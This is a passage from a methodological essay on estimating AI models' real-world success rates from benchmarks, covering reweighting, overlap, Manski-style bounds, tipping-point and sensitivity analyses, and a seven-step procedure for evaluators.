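The weights in the example add up to 80 × 0.375 + 20 × 2 = 70, and their squares add up to 80 × 0.375² + 20 × 2² = 91.25. The effective sample size is 70²/91.25, or about 54, so the weighted score from 100 tasks is roughly as precise as an unweighted score from 54. The 95% margin of error grows from about 8 points to about 13.

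An evaluator can also drop tasks instead of weighting them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a way to prune a benchmark until its mix of difficulty matches a chosen target. The method divides the target distribution into equal parts and, for each part, picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to the midpoint. Anyone can score the resulting benchmark without weights, but pruning usually wastes more data than weighting. In the example, the evaluator would keep all 20 partly specified tasks but only 15 of the 80 fully specified ones to reach the right ratio. The margin of error with those 35 tasks would be about 15 points.

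It is better to choose the right mix of tasks before running them. Hait points out in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) that the effective sample size is useful for data already collected, but an evaluator who knows the target shares in advance can sample in those proportions and avoid the loss. In the example, running 43 fully specified tasks and 57 partly specified ones would give a margin of error of about 9 points.

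If some tasks cost more to grade, standard survey theory recommends sampling each kind in proportion to

q_k · σ_k / √c_k,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the results within that kind and c_k is the cost of a task. If partly specified tasks cost four times as much to grade, the best split in the example is about 55 fully specified to 45 partly specified. The higher cost justifies running fewer of them, but still more than twice the benchmark's 20%.

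Hait tested the effect of sampling on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The test measured how many comparisons it took to establish which of two models was better while checking the results repeatedly. When the target weighted each subject by its number of questions, sampling every subject equally took a median of 33,085 comparisons. Sampling in proportion to the target took 25,485, or 23% fewer. Proportional sampling didn't help when the target emphasised science and mathematics.

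### Overlap, and the tasks a benchmark doesn't have

The benchmark in the example has no judgement tasks, so there is no result to give more weight to. In the formula for standardisation, s_k is missing for that kind, and the inverse-odds weight is 30/0. This violates the condition statisticians call **overlap** (or positivity), which requires every kind of target task to appear in the benchmark. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists overlap and equal difficulty as the two conditions for importance weighting, the general name for this kind of correction.

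The condition applies in only one direction. A benchmark can contain kinds of task that never occur in the target work, such as olympiad mathematics for a law firm, because the evaluator gives them a weight of zero.

Failure of overlap is the most serious limit of reweighting, because the bias comes from leaving out tasks that no program can check. Reweighting can correct for a benchmark that has too few of these tasks, but not for one that has none. The 68.6% describes only 70% of the real work, and an evaluator who reports it should say so. A reweighted score always lies between the lowest and highest success rates it combines, so even if the model succeeded on only 20% of judgement tasks, no weighting of the other two kinds could bring the score below 60%.

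An evaluator can easily hide the problem by accident, for example by using only two labels, "fully specified" and "not fully specified". The benchmark then contains both kinds of task, and the formula gives 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66% for all of the work. This estimate assumes that the model does as well on judgement tasks as on partly specified ones, and there is no evidence for that.

A regression model can hide it too. If the evaluator codes the kinds as 1, 2 and 3 and fits a straight line through 80% and 60%, the line predicts 40% for judgement tasks, which puts the total at 60%. Webster-Clark and colleagues list the ability to extrapolate as a strength of this method, and it can be when researchers have good reason to trust the shape of the curve. Here the 40% comes entirely from the decision to draw a straight line. The doubly robust method can't correct it, because the benchmark has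 no judgement tasks on which to measure the prediction errors.

Adding a single judgement task wouldn't be enough. If it replaced one of the fully specified tasks, it would carry 30% of the weight, and the effective sample size would fall to about 10. Whether the model passed that one task would change the estimate by 30 percentage points.

Real benchmarks often have this problem within a single job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) matches a business benchmark to US occupations and reports how many of each occupation's relevant work activities the benchmark covers. The score for survey researchers is 93%, but it comes from 13 items that cover only one of 11 relevant activities. Giving that score the weight of the whole occupation assumes that the other ten activities are equally easy.

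Medical researchers often deal with a lack of overlap by narrowing the claim. Li and colleagues restricted a cohort of more than 27,000 patients to the 6,158 who met the HIV trial's key entry criteria before comparing it with the trial. An evaluator can likewise limit the claim to the kinds of work a benchmark contains. Estimating performance on other work requires either new data from people who judge that work or explicit assumptions about it.

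### Where the target weights come from

The example gives the shares of real work, but in practice the evaluator has to choose them. Each choice yields an estimate of something different about the model.

**Employment and occupational data** are the natural choice for estimating how much of the economy's work a model can do. OpenAI used such data to choose the tasks for its GDPval benchmark, selecting nine industries that each contribute over 5% of US GDP, then the five knowledge-work occupations in each that pay the most in total wages. Weighting by wages counts an hour of a lawyer's work more than an hour of a clerk's, while weighting by employment counts the two workers equally. Both are reasonable, but a model that is good at legal work would look better when weighted by wages.

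The evaluator also needs weights for the tasks within each occupation. The O*NET database rates each task's importance to a job from 1 to 5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used these ratings as weights when averaging scores for how feasible it is to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning. The weighted and unweighted averages for occupations had a correlation of 0.9995, so the weights made almost no difference. Part of the reason may be that ratings from 1 to 5 can't vary much. The ratings also don't measure how much time people spend on a task or how clearly it is specified. To find out whether the split between fully specified, partly specified and judgement tasks is 30/40/30, an evaluator would have to sample actual work.

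**Usage logs** show what people ask AI to do now, so they can help a company estimate how well a model will serve its existing users, but they represent work as a whole poorly because people are selective about what they delegate. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares the use of Claude in different occupations with the share of each occupation's tasks that a frontier model should be able to do. The correlation is 0.60, and only 0.48 among cognitive occupations. Use therefore depends on much more than what models can do, perhaps including habit, price and company rules.

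Logs from one product may not represent AI use in general. *Working with AI* (2025), which uses conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, gives equal treatment to every work activity that makes up at least 0.05% of its data, partly because the data come only from consumers. This protects the study from an unrepresentative mix of users but discards the frequencies an evaluator would need as weights.

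Logs have an advantage over a curated list of topics because they reflect how often users run into each gap in a model's knowledge. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes these gaps as varying in size and points out that users run into large ones more often than small ones, just as a passenger who reaches a bus stop at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long interval between buses than a short one. Under the paper's simplest assumptions, the average error users experience is twice what a benchmark that counts every gap equally would suggest.

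The research firm SemiAnalysis chose the fields in GDPx, launched on November 1, 2026, by **expected impact**. Kan and colleagues argue that choosing fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, as in GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam*, was a mistake. They say that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. To track the most advanced models, they chose the fields where they expect those models to matter most, from chip design to AI alignment.

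This argument suits Kan and colleagues' purpose, but it would be a bad one for a government that wants to know how AI will affect employment, because office administration employs far more people than chip design. Impact is also harder to measure than wages or usage. Weights based on impact depend on somebody's forecast, and they should change as falling prices make strong models worth using for more kinds of work.

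GDPx also shows that a benchmark can have more than one reasonable set of weights. On the main leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 16.4%. The models' safety systems block some tasks, which lowers both scores. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second leaderboard that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, in effect giving those fields a weight of zero. They think either leaderboard could be called correct. A biology company should use the main one, since a blocked task still doesn't get done, while a researcher interested in what the models are able to do might prefer the second. But the second leaderboard also gives partial credit in law and finance, so readers can't tell how much of any change in score comes from the weights.

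The table below applies three sets of invented weights to the model in the example.

| Source of weights | Fully specified / partly specified / judgement | Reweighted score | Share of target work it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' working time | 30 / 40 / 30 | 68.6% | 70% |
| Usage logs | 60 / 35 / 5 | 72.6% | 95% |
| Expected impact | 10 / 30 / 60 | 65.0% | 40% |

The three scores are within 8 points of each other, but the share of the work they describe ranges from 40% to 95%. Reporting only the scores would make the choice of weights seem much less important than it is. It is also better to choose the weights before seeing the results, since a developer could otherwise pick the ones that favour its own model.

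### What happened when researchers reweighted model scores

Several recent papers have reweighted language-model evaluations or proposed ways to do it. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines a score weighted to match the tasks a model will meet in use, on the condition that the evaluated tasks overlap with them. Hait scored 15 models on MMLU with three sets of weights: equal weight for every subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The top model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6% respectively, and the order of all 15 models stayed the same.

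The changes were small partly because the three targets were similar, as Hait acknowledges. The top model also beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects, by 0.3 to 31.6 points. No set of weights could have reversed their order, though different weights could have put the lead anywhere in that range. If one model is better on every kind of task in a benchmark, evaluators don't need weights to decide which is better at those kinds of work. They still need weights to estimate how often either model succeeds, and kinds of task missing from the benchmark could still change the order.

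In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) searched for weights on about 21,000 benchmark questions that would reproduce a ranking of models by how helpful or honest their answers were. They learned the weights from small and medium-sized models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. For helpfulness, the unweighted benchmark score identified the preferred model in 54% of pairs, barely better than chance, and the weighted score did so in 78%.

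With a different measure of helpfulness, accuracy rose only from 48% to 62%, and picking the single best of the benchmarks' 52 tasks did equally well. The method also needed data from about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although an experiment with hindsight suggested that 20 well-chosen models could be enough.

Unlike the weights in the three-kind example, these weights aren't shares of anybody's work and can be negative, so the weighted total ranks models without estimating how often any of them succeeds. The preferences were also simulated. Reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer, scored the answers to a set of instruction-following prompts. A ranking by real users might be harder to reproduce.

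Even so, the result suggests that checkable questions can contain information about qualities they weren't written to measure. If that also held for judgement tasks, an evaluator could use checkable tasks to predict which models would do best at them. But people would first have to judge many models on judgement tasks, so that the evaluator could learn the weights from the resulting ranking.

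## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for tasks no benchmark covers

In the three-kind example, reweighting left 30% of the real work without an estimate, because the benchmark had no judgement tasks. The other two kinds contribute 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 percentage points to the model's overall success rate. If θ is its unknown success rate on judgement tasks,

overall success = 0.48 + 0.30θ.

An evaluator who doesn't know θ can still work out which overall rates are possible, and how far any assumption about θ narrows them.

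### The range without any assumptions

Because θ is a success rate, it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives an overall rate of 48%, and setting it to 1 gives 78%, so the true overall rate lies between these two **bounds**. If researchers assume nothing about the missing outcomes, the width of the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which is 30% here. Manski (2026) gives this general rule for missing data in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

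Even these bounds rule out some claims. The model succeeds on 80% of fully specified tasks, but it can't do 80% of the work, because succeeding on every judgement task would only bring it to 78%. It could do 76% of the work, matching its raw benchmark score, but only if it succeeds on 93% of judgement tasks.

A bigger benchmark wouldn't narrow the bounds. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. In the example, the 48 points have a margin of error of about 9 with 100 benchmark tasks and would have one of about 1 with 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, but the bounds would be 30 points apart in both cases.

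The evaluator does need to know how much of the work the benchmarks leave out. Manski (2025) points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that an experiment on part of a population gives bounds for the whole population if researchers know how large that part is. If the evaluator knows only that judgement tasks make up 20% to 40% of the work, with the other two kinds in the same ratio as before, the possible range widens to between 41% and 81%.

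Another source of data can narrow the range if it covers different tasks. Suppose a company's records cover 60% of the same work, and the model succeeded on 90% of that portion. The model's overall success rate is then between 54% and 94%. The true rate has to lie in both ranges, so it is between 54% and 78%, which is narrower than the original range even though the range from the records is wider. If the two ranges hadn't overlapped, at least one source would have to be wrong or describe different work.

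### Assuming that judgement tasks are no easier

The usual way to get a single number is to assume that the missing outcomes are like the observed ones. In the example, that means using 68.6%, the reweighted score for the two covered kinds, as the estimate for all the work. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. He proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility": conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

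*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) replaces the assumption that two groups have equal average outcomes with the weaker assumption that one group's average is at least as high as the other's. An evaluator could similarly assume that the model does no better on judgement tasks than on partly specified ones. Then θ is at most 60%, and overall success is between 48% and 66%.

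This range excludes the raw score of 76%. The upper limit of 66% gives fully specified tasks a weight of 30% and the 60% success rate on partly specified tasks a weight of 70%, whereas the raw score uses weights of 80% and 20%. The raw score will therefore be above the limit whenever the model does better on fully specified tasks than on partly specified ones. With only 100 benchmark tasks, the 20-point difference between the two success rates has a margin of error of 23 points, so an evaluator would need more tasks to be confident that the model does better on fully specified ones.

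Some evidence supports the assumption. When Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own tasks, they did better on well-defined work than on open-ended work, and developers can more easily train models on work that a program can check. But there are also reasons to doubt the assumption. In OpenAI's records, agents did far better at checking training runs, which can take judgement, than at complex coding for inference. Benchmark builders also prefer tasks that models fail, so a benchmark's partly specified tasks may be harder than everyday judgement tasks. And experts may accept bad advice that sounds plausible, which would raise the measured success rate on judgement tasks.

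The assumption only has to hold on average, so a few judgement tasks that the model does well wouldn't refute it. It would be refuted if experts accepted clearly more than 60% of the model's work on a random sample of judgement tasks.

How much an assumption like this helps depends on the data. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper found that a similar assumption did little by itself to bound the effect of schooling on wages, but gave fairly tight bounds when combined with two others. In the AI example, the evaluator could also assume that the model is at least as good at judgement tasks as its predecessor. If experts had accepted 20% of the predecessor's work, the range would narrow to between 54% and 66%. This added assumption seems reasonable for most new models, but a developer can improve a model at some tasks and make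 it worse at others.

### Tipping points

Sometimes it is easier to start from a conclusion and ask how low θ would have to be to overturn it. Medical researchers call this a tipping-point analysis and use it when patients drop out of a trial. In the classical version, they assign the missing patients the most extreme possible outcomes and check whether the trial's result still holds. *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up* traces this version to Akl and colleagues in 2012.

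The model can do more than half of the work if θ is above about 7%, because 0.48 + 0.30θ is then above 0.50. Other claims hold only if θ is much higher.

| Claim about the model | Success on judgement tasks that it requires |
|---|---|
| It can do more than half of the work | More than 7% |
| It can do at least 60% | At least 40% |
| It can do at least two thirds | At least 62% |
| It can do at least 76%, the raw score | At least 93% |
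| It can do at least 80% | Impossible |

Whether θ could be below 7% depends partly on what counts as success. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was below 7% in 2025 but has since passed 40%, so a rate that low looks unlikely for work of that kind. But no model fully met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task, so a rate below 7% is still a serious possibility for an employer with equally high standards.

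The 7% also doesn't account for sampling error. With 100 benchmark tasks, the 48 points could be as low as 39, and the model would then need to succeed on 37% of judgement tasks to do half of the work. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* also reports thresholds with and without sampling error, in a simulated study of patients who report their own health. The treatment's estimated benefit disappeared if treated patients who hadn't responded were 7.2 points worse off than predicted, but its confidence interval already included zero at 4.7 points. The paper compares the 7.2 points with the gaps of 4 to 6 points between responders and non-responders on known characteristics, and concludes that a hidden difference that large might be at the edge of what is plausible.

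Tipping points are especially useful for comparing models. Suppose a rival model succeeds on 70% of fully specified tasks and 50% of partly specified ones, which contributes 41 points to its overall rate. Without assumptions about judgement tasks, that rate is between 41% and 71%. The first model's range is 48% to 78%, so the bounds alone don't show which is better. But the rival is better overall only if it beats the first model by more than 23 points on judgement tasks. That lead would be large but perhaps not impossible, since two models with nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

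### When real tasks are harder than they look

So far, the example has assumed that real tasks are as hard as benchmark tasks of the same kind. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they apply a trial's results to other patients who have the same recorded characteristics. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, describe a way to relax it. They define a **bias function**, which for each treatment is

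u(x) = average outcome of trial patients with characteristics x − average outcome of other patients with characteristics x.

Researchers can't estimate u from the data because nobody has recorded outcomes for the patients outside the trial. Instead, they choose a range of plausible values, subtract each from the estimate, and report all the results.

Dahabreh and colleagues tried this on two centres from a hepatitis C drug trial, treating one centre's outcomes as unknown. The outcome was platelet count, and they based the range for u on how much its average varied across the trial's ten centres. They tried differences of up to 60 units, in either direction, between the drug's effects in the two centres. The estimated effect changed sign only when this difference exceeded about 25 to 30 units in one direction, so they called the results moderately sensitive.

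Subtraction doesn't suit success rates, because taking 70 points from a rate of 60% gives a negative number. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, offer a version for yes-or-no outcomes that multiplies the odds instead. If p is the success rate on benchmark tasks and k is the chosen multiplier,

success on real tasks of the same kind = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

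When k is 1, real and benchmark tasks are equally hard. When k is ½, a 60% success rate on the benchmark becomes 0.3/0.7, or 43%, on real tasks. The table applies several multipliers to the example. The last column keeps the assumption that the model does no better on judgement tasks than on real partly specified ones.

| Multiplier k | Fully specified | Partly specified | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
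| 2 | 89% | 75% | 57% to 79% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 48% to 66% |
| ½ | 67% | 43% | 37% to 50% |
| ¼ | 50% | 27% | 26% to 34% |

The claim that the model can do more than half of the work seemed safe when only θ was uncertain. But if the odds of success on real tasks are half those on benchmark tasks, the claim is false for every value of θ, as long as the assumption about judgement tasks holds. An evaluator who considered only the missing kind of task would have overlooked this larger threat to the conclusion.

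A multiplier of ½ is quite possible. Dahabreh and colleagues suggest basing the range on how much results vary between similar studies or groups of patients. Codex succeeded on 82% of one set of the command-line tasks compared earlier and 23% of the other, so its odds of success differed by a factor of 15. That comparison is extreme, but a factor of two is far smaller.

This method still requires overlap, so it can't estimate the success rate for judgement tasks. The table therefore gives a range for overall success.

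### Why selection models rarely suit benchmarks

Researchers who use a bias function must choose how much the missing cases might differ from the observed ones. Selection models, which the economist James Heckman introduced, instead try to estimate the difference from the data. They need a selection variable, which affects whether researchers observe an outcome but is otherwise unrelated to it.

In HIV surveys, for example, some people refuse the test, possibly because they suspect they are infected. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer's identity as the selection variable. Some interviewers persuade more people to take the test than others, but which interviewer a person gets is plausibly unrelated to whether they have HIV. If the more persuasive interviewers also find a higher rate of infection, the people who refuse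 are probably more likely to be infected.

Corrected estimates can vary a lot with the method used. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, 27% of the women who took an HIV test were positive, and adjusting for recorded characteristics gave an estimate of 28%. Selection models gave estimates between 33% and 39%, depending on the type of model and on whether the selection variable was the interviewer, a food voucher or both. One of the voucher estimates had a confidence interval from 23% to 42%.

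A good selection variable for benchmarks is hard to find. A coding task is more likely to enter a benchmark if its project already has thorough tests, but such projects may also have tidier code that is easier for a model to work on. A permissive licence also makes a project easier to include, but may make its code more likely to be in the model's training data.

Judgement tasks pose a worse problem because no benchmark builder can write a program that checks, for example, whether a research group chose the right project, whereas a persuasive interviewer can get a reluctant person to take an HIV test. With no judgement tasks in the data, a selection model's estimate for them would come from its assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

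Selection models might work for tasks that are difficult but not impossible to check. An organisation could assign proposed tasks at random to builders, some of whom manage to write graders for more tasks than others. The builder would then serve as the selection variable, as the interviewer does in surveys. But builders often simplify a task to make it checkable, which changes how hard it is. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* recommends selection models for some surveys, but its conditions for using them include a plausible selection variable, which benchmarks seldom have.

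### Why thousands of tasks can be worth eleven

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average based on part of a population:

error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

Here f is the share of the population that researchers have recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between an item's outcome and whether researchers recorded it. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. When a model does better on the tasks that benchmarks cover than on other tasks, ρ is positive.

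For a benchmark, f can stand for the share of target tasks that belong to the kinds it covers. Suppose f is 0.1, ρ is 0.1, and the model succeeds on half of all the target tasks, which makes σ 0.5. The error is

0.1 × √(0.9/0.1) × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15 points.

The model therefore succeeds on 65% of the covered tasks and about 48% of the others. The earlier identity gives the same selection gap of 15 points, since 0.9 × (65 − 48.3) ≈ 15. Here, a correlation of only 0.1 corresponds to a difference of almost 17 points between covered and uncovered tasks.

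An estimate from a random sample of n tasks has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 15 points when n is about 11. A benchmark with thousands of covered tasks is therefore about as accurate for estimating success on all the target tasks as expert grades on 11 of them chosen at random.

Nobody can estimate ρ from the benchmark alone, because it contains only recorded tasks. Meng suggests using similar datasets to find a plausible range. Mathematics also limits the range. If the model succeeds on half of the target tasks and f is 1%, ρ can't be much above 0.1. If f were the number of tasks in the benchmark divided by the number in the world, say 500 out of a million, ρ couldn't be above about 0.02. Letting f describe the kinds of task covered is less confusing.

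Vaccine surveys in 2021 showed how large these errors can be. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose. By May, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. An Axios and Ipsos survey with about 1,000 responses per round and more careful recruitment was off by about 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

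The Census Bureau had weighted its responses by age, sex, race, education and state, but the bias remained. The errors had also grown from a few points in January, so the big surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising as well as its level. An evaluator who trusts a benchmark's trend but not its level could likewise overstate how fast AI capabilities are improving.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to this analysis, argues that ρ doesn't account for survey errors other than sampling bias, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. This warning applies to AI evaluation too, because Meng's formula assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. A benchmark's grading gap therefore needs a separate correction.

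### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Many researchers dislike bounds because they want a single number. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but according to Manski, Cochran later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that when credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. Dahabreh and colleagues also defend reporting a range as a way to encourage "inferential modesty".

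The width of the bounds depends on which work the reader cares about. The table uses the three sets of weights from the reweighting example.

| Source of weights | Share of judgement tasks | No assumptions | Judgement tasks no easier than partly specified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' working time | 30% | 48% to 78% | 48% to 66% |
| Usage logs | 5% | 69% to 74% | 69% to 72% |
| Expected impact | 60% | 26% to 86% | 26% to 62% |

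For the work in the usage logs, the bounds are narrow enough for almost any purpose. For the work chosen by expected impact, they are 60 points apart without assumptions, and Cochran's complaint seems justified. But the reweighted score of 65% for that work looks precise only because it leaves out the judgement tasks, and it is above the 62% limit in the last column. The width of the bounds shows how much of the work nobody has measured, and quoting 65% for all of it would hide that.

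Bounds can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose a manager's staff succeed on 40% of judgement tasks, and the model's success rate, θ, is between 0% and 60%. Giving all the tasks to the model could produce up to 40 fewer successes per 100 tasks than the best choice, and giving them all to the staff could produce up to 20 fewer. Manski recommends choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, a rule called minimax regret, and shows that it often leads to splitting the work. Here the manager would give a random third of the tasks to the model, which limits the loss to about 13 successes per 100 tasks whatever θ is. If experts then judged the model's third, the manager could also estimate θ.

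## A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can combine these corrections into a seven-step procedure. Published work already recommends some of the steps. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks, includes a checklist for benchmark builders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI is automating AI research. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how to collect tasks that are hard to grade. The parts marked "synthesis" adapt methods from medicine and survey statistics.

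| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the target tasks and their shares of the work | Published: *Measuring what Matters* for the definition. The shares come from survey methods. |
| 2. Record every task left out, and why | Synthesis, from a question in the medical checklist QUADAS-2 |
| 3. Draw tasks from real work | Published: *Benchmarking Real Work* |
| 4. Hand-grade random samples of passes and failures | Partly published: Chan and colleagues propose random checks of AI output. Sampling failures separately is synthesis. |
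| 5. Hand-grade a random sample of uncheckable tasks | Kinniment and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used hand grading. Random sampling and weighting are synthesis. |
| 6. Report raw, corrected and bounded figures together | Synthesis |
| 7. Repeat for each model generation | Hong repeated Epoch's test on newer models. Repeating the corrections is synthesis. |

### Stating the target tasks

In *Measuring what Matters*, 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A list of tasks is harder to misread than a word like "reasoning".

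Existing task lists can be too coarse. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) notes that the US database's entry for computer research scientists includes tasks as vague as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, such as monitoring training runs, and rated how far AI automates each one. It split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. Evaluators could use the same rule, because a category that mixes easy and hard tasks makes reweighting unreliable.

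The evaluator also needs to know what share of the work each kind of task makes up. Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how researchers divide their time, but note that it could miss time spent thinking about a problem away from the office. The software would therefore probably undercount judgement tasks. If it recorded them as 20% of the work in the running example instead of 30%, and the model succeeded on 40% of them, the estimate of overall success would be 63% instead of 60%.

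Someone choosing between two models for work much like the benchmark's can probably skip the later steps, but a ranking isn't enough for some other purposes. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores put models in roughly the right order, but that an order can't show how fast AI is progressing. An employer also can't tell from the order whether to hand over a task. The top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index have roughly equal scores, but Hong found that one did much better on Epoch's own work and that neither met the employee standard.

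### Recording what the benchmark leaves out

According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the freelancing site Upwork tested three models on 322 real jobs and disclosed that it had excluded open-ended and complex work, so readers know the results don't cover it. If a benchmark builder also reports how many tasks it excluded for each reason, readers can calculate bounds.

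Suppose a benchmark builder considers 1,000 real tasks and keeps 650. It drops 200 because their results are hard to check, and 150 because every model already does them well. A new model succeeds on 325 of the remaining 650, a score of 50%. If we assume it also succeeds on the 150 easy tasks, its score rises to 475 out of 800, or 59%. It could fail or succeed on all 200 of the hard-to-check tasks, so its success rate on the original 1,000 is between 47.5% and 67.5%.

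If the builder had recorded only that it dropped 350 tasks, the range would run from 32.5% to 67.5%. Recording why each task was dropped takes almost no effort and, in this example, narrows the range by 15 percentage points.

### Collecting tasks from real work

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used complete real-world tasks, and only 17% used any random sampling. Tasks taken from convenient sources can mislead. For example, the review notes that exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers.

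*GDPval* builds each task from something a professional actually produced, and experts compare the model's version with the professional's. *Benchmarking Real Work* suggests collecting tasks while people do their normal jobs:

1. Before starting, an engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down the broad aim.
2. The engineer does the work and saves the result.
3. An AI model expands the aim into full instructions and writes grading criteria, which a person can check.
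4. An agent attempts the task from the original copy.
5. A model grades the attempt using the criteria, or the engineer judges whether it could replace their own work.

The engineer has just done the task, so judging another attempt should be quick. But the full instructions may include things the engineer discovered only while doing it, which would make the agent's task easier than the engineer's. An evaluator could test for this by giving some agents only the broad aim. Engineers may also prefer solutions that resemble their own, so a colleague should grade some of the attempts.

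Choosing the tasks at random also matters, for example by taking every tenth item on a team's list, because engineers who volunteer tasks may pick tidy ones. The post acknowledges that its method would still miss the tasks that are hardest to grade, such as writing strategy documents and doing exploratory research. It suggests testing those skills as parts of larger projects with clear goals. This may help, but it makes it difficult to tell why a model failed.

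### Checking the automated grader

In the fourth step, experts check a random sample of the attempts that the automated grader passed and a random sample of those it failed. Evaluators then use the formulas for grader error to calculate a corrected success rate.

Chan and colleagues propose a similar check inside AI companies. Each company would take random samples of AI-written code changes, data analyses and training logs, then record any defects and when somebody found them. Some defects appear only after the work is in use, so experts who grade patches on the day an agent writes them will accept some bad ones. Rechecking a few accepted patches after several months would show how often this happens. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes.

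### What 40 judgement tasks can show

Without any results on judgement tasks, the bounds on overall success in the running example were 48% and 78%. Suppose experts now grade the model's work on 40 randomly chosen judgement tasks and accept 16. That is 40%, so the overall estimate is

0.48 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.60, or 60%.

An exact 95% confidence interval for the judgement tasks runs from 25% to 57%. These tasks are 30% of the work, so overall success is between about 55% and 65%, counting only their sampling error. Testing 40 tasks has narrowed the overall range from 30 points to about 10. Four successes out of 10 would have given 52% to 70%, and 64 out of 160 would have given 58% to 62%, so the first few tasks narrow the range most.

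The other success rates have sampling error too. If they come from 100 benchmark tasks, 80 fully specified and 20 partly specified, the full interval is about 50% to 70%. Nearly three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the 20 partly specified tasks, so the evaluator should add more of those before grading another batch of judgement tasks.

Better prompts might close the gap, but they can also raise the benchmark score, so the gap narrows only if they help more on the missing tasks. If better prompts raised success on judgement tasks from 16 to 22 out of 40 and changed nothing else, the overall estimate would rise to 64.5%.

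The evaluator can put equal effort into prompting for verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks, and report how much. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, uses a rough standard of half a day spent trying to get a model to do a task. To show what ordinary users would get, the evaluator should also report results with the prompts they would write.

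### Grading costs

Expert grading is slow and expensive, but RAND notes that model graders often disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields. *Benchmarking Real Work* suggests that grading an attempt should take about 5% of the time a person needs to do the task. At that rate, an attempt at an eight-hour task would take 24 minutes to grade, and 40 such attempts would take 16 hours.

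Timing people on a task costs far more than grading a model's attempt at it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 to time one person on a 160-hour task, at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. If grading a model's attempt took 5% of that time, it would cost $400 at the same rate. An evaluator who wants a success rate rather than a time horizon doesn't need the timing and can spend the money on grading.

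The 5% figure is a target, and an expert who hasn't done the task will probably need longer. The post also says that borderline attempts take the most effort to grade. Grading may therefore take more effort as models go from failing badly to nearly succeeding.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the evaluator has a budget for 100 expert verdicts. The automated grader has already marked enough attempts to establish its pass rates precisely, at 85% for fully specified tasks and 75% for partly specified ones. The survey rule for choosing benchmark tasks also works here. If every check costs the same, the number of verdicts in each group should be proportional to the group's share of the work times the standard deviation of the experts' verdicts within it.

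The standard deviation is largest when experts accept about half of the work, and small when they accept nearly all or nearly none. The evaluator has to guess the acceptance rates beforehand, perhaps from the previous model's rates.

| Group | Share of work | Experts expected to accept | Best split of 100 checks | Split with at least 10 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified, passed | 25.5% | 93% | 17 | 15 |
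| Fully specified, failed | 4.5% | 5% | 3 | 10 |
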